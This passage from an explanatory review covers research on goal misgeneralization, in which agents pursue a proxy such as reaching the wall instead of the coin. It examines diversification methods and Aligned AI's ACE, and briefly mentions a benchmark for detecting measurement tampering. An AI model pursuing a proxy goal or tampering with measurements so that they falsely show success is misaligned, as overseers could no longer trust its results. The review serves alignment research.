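Pagliardini and colleagues object that mutual information is the wrong measure of diversity. In the example with cows and camels, suppose that every unlabelled photograph shows either a cow on sand or a camel on grass. The ground head and the animal head then always give opposite answers, so their mutual information is 0.69, the maximum. DivDis would penalize this pair, which is the one the designer wants. It would penalize the pair less if the second head used the animal in half of the photographs and the ground in the rest.

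*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) shows that D-BAT works best when the intended and misleading features agree on none of the unlabelled examples, and DivDis works best when they agree on half. On images that join a digit to a car or truck, accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the share differed from the method's best. When the features agreed on every unlabelled example, both methods necessarily fell to chance.

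The strong results for DivDis are therefore less general than they look. Its Waterbirds, digit-and-vehicle and X-ray tests all used unlabelled data balanced between matching and mismatching backgrounds, digits or drains, which is close to the mixture that suits DivDis. A designer who doesn't know which feature is misleading can't measure the share of mismatching examples, and so can't tell which method to use.

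Results also depend on the network's architecture and pretraining. Benoit and colleagues report drops of up to 20 points on Waterbirds and Office-Home when they replaced the best combination of the two with the second best. By changing only the unlabelled data, they could make a simple network generalize while a ResNet-18 performed at chance, or the reverse. Inductive bias still determines which alternative a second head learns first, even when training encourages diversity.

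Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from training more than two heads. Lee and colleagues did find some on the four-block images, which were built to have four separate features. Going from two heads to four raised accuracy from 66.5% to 75.1% on house numbers and from 62.5% to 66.1% on clothing. On photographs, accuracy with four heads was 53.4%, still far below the possible 68.7%.

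Heads can also disagree about something irrelevant. Suppose all the training photographs were taken by day and half of the unlabelled ones at dusk. A second head could use the ground by day and reverse its answers at dusk. It would fit the training data, and its mutual information with the first head would be zero, although neither head uses the animal. A few labels would show that both heads are wrong about half the time, but choosing between them could not produce a head that uses the animal. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in D-BAT, which fails if telling the unlabelled data apart from the training data is easier than learning a different feature. The best weight for its penalty ranged from 0.000001 to 1 across their experiments, partly because larger networks can find this shortcut more easily.

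### Moving from classifiers to agents

The experiments with these three methods used classifiers. The most direct way to apply them to CoinRun would be to train two heads to predict the reward, then run them on unlabelled screenshots with the coin in unusual places. One head might predict a reward for touching the coin and the other for reaching the wall, and a person could say which is right. If the simulator already calculates the correct reward in those levels, the designer can train on them instead of asking. Asking is more useful when new situations are available but nobody has written a reliable reward for them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future work, in which training would treat the true goal as undetermined in the rare levels that distinguish the candidate goals.

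Choosing the correct reward head would not by itself fix a policy that had already learned to run to the right. The agent would still need training with that head in levels where the two goals differ.

The heads could instead be policies, each choosing actions. They would then be more likely to disagree in irrelevant ways, because two policies with the same goal can jump at different moments or take different routes. The company Aligned AI describes ACE, its algorithm for CoinRun, in *CoinRun* (2023).

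### Asking an expert during deployment

An agent with a single policy can also get help when it meets something unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent on standard levels and a second, the expert, on levels with displaced coins. Whenever the first agent's uncertainty passed a threshold, the expert chose its next action. They ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared methods at equal rates of asking for help.

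They first measured uncertainty from the probabilities the agent gave to its possible actions. The agent reached the coin more often with any of the five measures than it did alone, even if it asked for help very rarely. But it seldom asked near the coin. It made most of its requests at the far wall, after it had run past the coin.

Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector, a program that learns what training observations look like and gives a high score to anything different. The results barely improved when the detector was applied to the pixels and improved more when it was applied to the agent's internal features, but even then the requests showed no relation to the coin's appearance.

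Asking at random moments worked significantly better than asking based on action probabilities, and about as well as asking based on the anomaly detector. Much of the benefit therefore came from having an expert play part of the level, whatever prompted the request. Random requests probably did well because many came early, before the agent had passed the coin.

To test how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained two rules for when the expert should act directly on the displaced-coin levels, which a real designer could not do. Both rules beat every other method, and even the expert playing alone. The rule that received the pixels called the expert in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule that received the first agent's internal features called the expert in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near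 ledges.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal features do not represent the coin. Their evidence is indirect, because a rule that uses those features could ignore the coin even if the features represented it. Earlier results from Langosco and colleagues are mixed. Their critic seemed to ignore the coin, but their agents did slightly better than they would have if the coin had been invisible.

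If the features do not represent the coin, adding new heads to a trained agent could not produce a head that seeks it. Pagliardini and colleagues make the same point about fixed image networks, which may have discarded the feature that a new classifier needs. DivDis trains the shared network together with the heads, so its penalty could in principle force the network to represent the coin.

Even information that an agent receives directly may not change its behavior. Shah and colleagues describe a sphere-visiting agent that received its previous reward as an input but still followed a partner that led it into repeated penalties.

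Disagreement between models might be a better trigger for questions. Pagliardini and colleagues trained image classifiers on five types of object and tested them on unfamiliar types. Ordinary ensembles often gave their answers a probability above 0.9, while most D-BAT ensembles stayed below 0.7. Trinh and colleagues did not test such an ensemble in CoinRun. Their agent also did not learn from the expert's actions, so it would have needed the same help in every new level.

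### Using a language model's judgement

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, replaced the human expert with GPT-4 Turbo. They used the maze in which the cheese appears within a region at the upper right during training and anywhere in testing. Their method has five steps:

1. Train the agent for two thirds of its 75 million time steps with the ordinary reward.
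2. Give GPT-4 a description of the task and 300 records of the agent's behaviour, and ask how the agent might fail elsewhere.
3. Build the new mazes that it suggests and record the agent in them.
4. Ask GPT-4 which of two recorded attempts is better, for 1,800 pairs, and train a reward model on the answers.
5. Finish training the agent in the original mazes with this reward model.

In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the training mazes could not distinguish the cheese from its location. It also raised other possible problems, but the researchers chose the one they already knew to be real. The result is therefore weaker evidence that a language model could direct the whole process when nobody knows the proxy.

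GPT-4's comparisons were noisy. It chose the second attempt in 56% of pairs and the first in 43%, so the researchers showed it each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. When the resulting reward model clearly favored one attempt, it matched GPT-4's label at least 95% of the time, but it identified only about half of the clear preferences.

The agent earned more reward in the test mazes for seven of the ten region sizes and about the same for the other three. The largest improvement came at size 4. Performance in the training mazes stayed at the maximum throughout. Nait El Barj and Sautory attribute the improvement to the reward model having learned to penalize going to the upper right when the cheese was elsewhere.

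The method gave no improvement at size 1, where the cheese never moved in training. GPT-4 had identified the ambiguity and the reward model had been trained on mazes that resolved it, but the last third of training returned to mazes where the cheese was in the corner. Even a reward model that rewarded only reaching the cheese would reward an agent for going to the corner in those mazes. Continuing in the new mazes would have avoided this, and the researchers mention it as the obvious course, but they assume that the designer cannot change the training environment or lacks a reward for the new mazes.

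The designers' description of the task in words settled the question. A designer could also give the agent such a description as input. But if every standard CoinRun level came with the instruction "get the coin", the agent could ignore the words and still earn full reward. To make use of the words, it would have to train on different instructions with targets in different places, or start from a network that had already learned what "coin" means.

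## Aligned AI's concept extrapolation and the CoinRun claim

Aligned AI, a company in Oxford, used the strategy of learning several candidate goals with a CoinRun agent. In September 2023 the company announced that it was the first to surpass the CoinRun test. Its agent received no rewards on levels where the coin had moved, but it did receive one answer from a person. It then got the coin in 71.70% of such levels, compared with 59.13% for an ordinary agent.

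Stuart Armstrong, previously a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Rebecca Gorman founded Aligned AI (Fortune, 2023). EA Forum's *Aligned AI* describes the company as a benefit corporation that launched in February 2022 to reduce existential risk from AI. The following month, Armstrong described the company's central belief that learning to extend values from one context to another is necessary and almost sufficient for AI alignment.

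### Model splintering and why goals need extending

In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong defines model splintering as what happens when the features or concepts behind a goal break down. Concept extrapolation is the attempt to extend the goal beyond that point. Some cases are trivial, such as deciding whether a car painted a new colour is still a car. In others, an old concept has several possible successors, as when "temperature" could refer to a quantity in physics or to how hot a person feels.

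CoinRun can be described in these terms with two features: whether the agent has touched the coin and whether it has reached the end of the level. The table is a simplified illustration in which the two events are simultaneous in training and the only rewards are 0 and 1.

| What the agent has done | Reward in training | "Get the coin" | "Reach the end" | "Do both" | "Do either" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
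| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Touched the coin and reached the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Touched the coin only | Never occurs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reached the end only | Never occurs | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Moving the coin creates the situations in the last two rows, and training doesn't specify a reward for either. Each of the four goals is a way of assigning the missing rewards.

Armstrong has also sketched a general formalism in which a world model is a set of features with a probability distribution over their values. To compare two models, one translates the features of the first into those of the second and checks whether the distributions still match. For example, the ideal gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature. A more detailed model with one kind of bouncing atom reproduces the law statistically, so it only refines the old model. A model with several kinds of atom makes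 somewhat different predictions, and a distance between the distributions can measure the difference. Armstrong told AXRP that he did not know whether the formalism would be useful except as a thinking tool.

He argues for extending goals because a system becomes more capable partly by improving its model of the world. If its goal is still defined in terms of the old model, the improvement can give it new, unwanted ways to satisfy that definition. He imagines a system that earns reward for producing images labelled "happy". At first, the images with "happy" written on them always show smiling people. The system then learns to write "happy" on a picture of someone who isn't smiling. Recognizing faces and words more reliably would not help it determine whether the reward was for the smiles or the word.

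Concept extrapolation goes further than most work on distribution shift, which aims to keep a model accurate when its inputs change. *Concept Extrapolation*, a collection of posts by Aligned AI's founders, starts from the premise that training data will always be insufficient, so something has to extend the goal beyond them. This premise is too strong for CoinRun, since Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by moving the coin in 2% of training levels. It is more plausible for goals such as human flourishing, where a designer cannot list the situations that matter, let alone reward the right behaviour in them.

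CoinRun is also an easy case of extrapolation because everyone agrees on the answer. The designers wanted the agent to get the coin, and that goal is just as clear when the coin is moved. An agent can pass the test by recovering that goal, without having to extend a concept whose meaning people would dispute.

### What unlabelled data contribute

Armstrong's work on image classifiers changed how he thought about the candidates. One task used images of two handwritten digits, one above the other. Images with two zeros had the label "zero", and images with two ones had the label "one". A person sees two features that could explain the labels, the top digit and the bottom digit. But a classifier could use any of hundreds of features, such as the upper left curve of one zero.

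Unlabelled images narrow down the candidates. If many of the images show a zero above a one, or the reverse, the useful candidates are the top digit and the bottom digit. If they instead combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, different candidates become useful. In CoinRun, levels with displaced coins serve the same purpose because they show that the coin and the end wall can be in different places.

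Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, objected that the world is always producing new features. His example was the Bitcoin blockchain, which grows longer almost every day. A goal could extend in the normal way or reverse once the chain reached some new length, and both versions would fit all the past data. Armstrong agreed that the number of possible extrapolations is huge and always growing. He proposed scoring them on several criteria at once, including simplicity, not reversing without a reason, and fit with people's preferences about their own preferences. He compared the difficulty to the problem of induction in science. He outlined this approach without giving an algorithm, and the CoinRun experiment, in which ACE had two hypotheses, did not test it.

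### How ACE trained the agent

ACE stands for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation". *CoinRun*, the company's paper on the experiment, describes the procedure as follows:

1. Train in levels where the coin is always at the right, and record which situations bring a reward and which do not. Each record contains the last two images of the game, so that it captures the agent's movement, and a grey bar whose shade gives the agent's action.
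2. Explore 50 levels with the coin at random places, moving mainly right. Save the images from the first 50 time steps in each level, without any rewards.
3. Use ACE to compare the new images with the old records and produce two hypotheses about the reward, R₀ and R₁. In this case R₀ corresponded to going right and R₁ to getting the coin.
4. Show a person two images, one that scores highly under each hypothesis, and ask which is correct. The person chooses the image for R₁.
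5. Train the agent for 100,000 time steps in levels with displaced coins, using R₁ in place of the real reward.

The exploration produced at most 2,500 time steps of images. The final training was also short, at 0.05% of the standard agent's 200 million steps. But it took place in levels where the two goals differ, and Nait El Barj and Sautory left out this training.

The person's choice between two answers supplied one bit of information. The rest of what the agent needed came from the new levels, which separated the coin from the wall, and from ACE, which turned that difference into two hypotheses that a person could recognize. If R₁ had meant "do both", the same question could have led to a different goal.

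Armstrong and colleagues also trained a "prudent" agent that did not use the answer and maximized the average of R₀ and R₁. This can work when one path satisfies both goals, as when the agent collects the coin on its way to the end. Averaging gives less protection when the goals conflict. If one plan scores 0.9 and 0.2 on the two goals and another scores 0.5 on both, the averages are 0.55 and 0.50, so the agent picks the lopsided plan. Adding the logarithms instead, which Armstrong mentioned to AXRP as one option, gives −1.71 and −1.39 and favours the balanced plan. He acknowledged that such combinations do not really work for directly opposed goals.

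### What the scores measure

Each agent played 50,000 levels with the coin placed at random. The baseline was a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Points above the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE agent with the human answer | 71.70% | 16.20 |

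The paper calls the ACE agent's result "more than four-fold" better than the standard agent's. This compares their margins over the baseline, which were 16.20 and 3.63 percentage points, a ratio of about 4.5. The ACE agent's success rate was 12.57 percentage points higher than the standard agent's, and it still missed the coin in 28.30% of levels.

Subtracting the baseline is reasonable, because a player that only heads right picks up more than half of the coins by accident. However, the ratio is very sensitive to the baseline because its denominator is small. With the same two agents, the ratio would have been about 2.5 if the baseline had scored five points lower, and 8.7 if it had scored two points higher. The difference in points is more stable.

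About half of that difference did not depend on the human answer. The prudent agent beat the standard agent by 6.29 points, and choosing R₁ added another 6.28. The standard error of each score is only about 0.2 points, so chance variation between test levels cannot explain gains this large. Variation between training runs remains a possible explanation, because the paper gives a single score for each method and no spread across repeated runs.

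An agent trained with the real reward on randomly placed coins would show the best score to expect, but Armstrong and colleagues do not report results for such an agent. If it would get every coin, ACE closed 31% of the gap between the standard agent's score and the best score. If it would get 85% of the coins, ACE closed 49% of the gap, and if it would get 75%, ACE closed 79%. The result could therefore be a modest improvement or most of what was possible.

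Trinh and colleagues trained an agent of this kind as the expert for their experiments on asking for help. They also scored each run by whether the agent got the coin, but they show the expert's average reward only on a graph. Even that agent's score would not be a strict upper limit, because combining its actions with the ordinary agent's worked better than using the expert alone.

Armstrong and colleagues count every missed coin in the 28.30%, even if the agent got stuck or died on the way, so the figure is not a rate of goal misgeneralization either. Langosco and colleagues excluded such cases. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their score for the standard agent is quite different from the earlier one, and report that one of the original authors confirmed the difference in baselines and considered the new scoring method reasonable. This answers the objection that the measure is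 unfair, but readers still cannot compare the 71.70% directly with the earlier results.

Giving the standard agent another 100,000 steps on the new levels with "go right" as its reward would have been a useful control, because the ACE agent may have gained some points from the extra practice rather than from its new goal. This effect was probably small, since the levels have the same kinds of obstacles and the added training was so brief. The agents' behaviour is also evidence that the goal changed. In one level, both agents passed the coin, but the ACE agent went back for it while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. In another, the standard agent stayed at the left, away from some monsters, while the ACE agent went straight to a coin near them. These examples were selected by the researchers, so they show that the new behaviour occurs but not how often.

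### Whether ACE solved the problem

Armstrong and colleagues subtitle their paper "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation" and call the problem solvable in the introduction, but their evidence comes from one game and one known pair of goals. They did not test ACE on the cheese maze, Keys and Chests, or the maze in which the agent could follow either colour or shape. In their conclusion, they call success in one environment "a good start" and write that ACE should be able to solve many of these tests because it does not depend on a particular type of model. They also write that it could scale to a full solution.

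Aligned AI's press release went further than the paper, saying that ACE worked out, without new reward information, that it should go for the coin, "just as a human would". The release did not mention that a person had chosen between the two hypotheses. The prudent agent, which did not have this help, scored 65.42%. A human player would also know from other games that coins are worth collecting, but in the experiment that knowledge came from the person who picked the image.

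Press coverage was unclear on the same point. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough*, was cautious about whether the result would hold up in real-world testing, but described ACE as testing which of its two hypotheses best explains the new data. Levels without rewards provide no evidence for one hypothesis over the other, so the procedure in the paper needs an answer from a person. Kahn also presented 59% as the previous best score, but it came from a standard agent that Aligned AI had trained for comparison. The experiment did not include DivDis or any other rival method.

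Armstrong had already responded on AXRP to the objection that the approach relies on people. He called asking a human a "practical stopgap" for current systems and said it would ultimately not work. He thought getting the right goal among the candidates was harder than choosing it from them. The CoinRun paper also says that later versions will make the choice themselves. The experiment gives his view some support, since the prudent agent improved without any choice between goals. But a system that chooses alone still needs some basis for preferring coins to walls, and the unrewarded levels do not provide one.

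A bigger limitation of the claim is that ACE had access to the test conditions. It explored levels with displaced coins, trained in more of them, and then played new levels from the same generator. This is a form of domain adaptation, so ACE, like DivDis and D-BAT, could not prevent the first failures if the new situation appeared only after deployment. Benoit and colleagues found that methods of this type are highly sensitive to the mix of unlabelled data. Armstrong and colleagues tested only one mix, in which the coin was placed at random in every new level.

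The founders wanted to reduce this dependence. Armstrong told Kahn that he had seen good progress with half as many examples and that the company was aiming for "zero shot" learning, in which the system finds the right objective the first time it encounters unfamiliar data. Kahn's example was the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Kahn said its training data had shown people crossing only at crosswalks. A car could not explore 50 crossings away from crosswalks first, and it would have no time to consult anyone or practise a new policy. Cutting the number of examples would therefore remove only one obstacle.

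Other researchers could not check the central step when the paper appeared. The paper describes ACE's inputs and outputs, but calls the algorithm proprietary and does not explain how ACE generates the hypotheses. Kahn reported that a patent was pending and that investors had recently put in $730,000 at a valuation of $24 million. A reader of *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI* had already objected that Armstrong pointed to an exciting development without explaining it.

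The paper does establish the narrower but still useful result that a reward inferred from unlabelled images can redirect a trained policy, at least partly, with very little further training. Armstrong and colleagues believed they were the first to apply this type of method to reinforcement learning.

### ACE since 2023

Neither Aligned AI nor any independent group appears to have published a replication of the CoinRun result or a higher score for ACE. The products Aligned AI listed in its announcement provide neither. They were a tool for screening prompts that try to bypass a chatbot's safeguards, an algorithm that makes language models produce gender-neutral text, and a measure of gender bias. In November 2025, the company was sharing commentary on the finances of AI companies and a podcast in which Gorman discusses the secrecy of technology firms (Aligned AI, 2025).

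The research continued with *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method, also called ACE, for learning several concepts that fit the training data but give different predictions on some new, unlabelled inputs. The method uses self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions, and encourages confident, selective disagreement.

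Requiring hypotheses to disagree on only some inputs addresses a weakness of earlier methods such as D-BAT. If the coin is beside the wall in 80 of 100 new levels, the correct pair of hypotheses should agree on those 80 and differ on the other 20. D-BAT would penalize the pair for each agreement. A selective method can avoid penalizing those 80 agreements, but it still needs an estimate of how many inputs the hypotheses should differ on.

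Daniels and colleagues report that ACE matches or outperforms existing methods on a set of benchmarks in which a misleading feature fits every training label, as the coin's position does in standard CoinRun, and that it remains robust when the training data contain exceptions. These benchmarks test classifiers, so they provide evidence about generating candidate concepts but not about redirecting an agent. They also say that ACE still has important limitations.

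ACE's application to language models is closer to the case of the engineer whose labels miss subtle flaws in code. The task is to detect measurement tampering, where something interferes with the measurements so that they falsely indicate a good outcome. ACE was competitive on a benchmark for this task without using the untrusted measurements that other methods can use.

Daniels and colleagues also claim a principled way to select models without labels, which would help with the difficulty of tuning invariance methods that DomainBed exposed. Such a procedure could identify a model that has cleanly separated two concepts, but it could not determine which one the designer meant.
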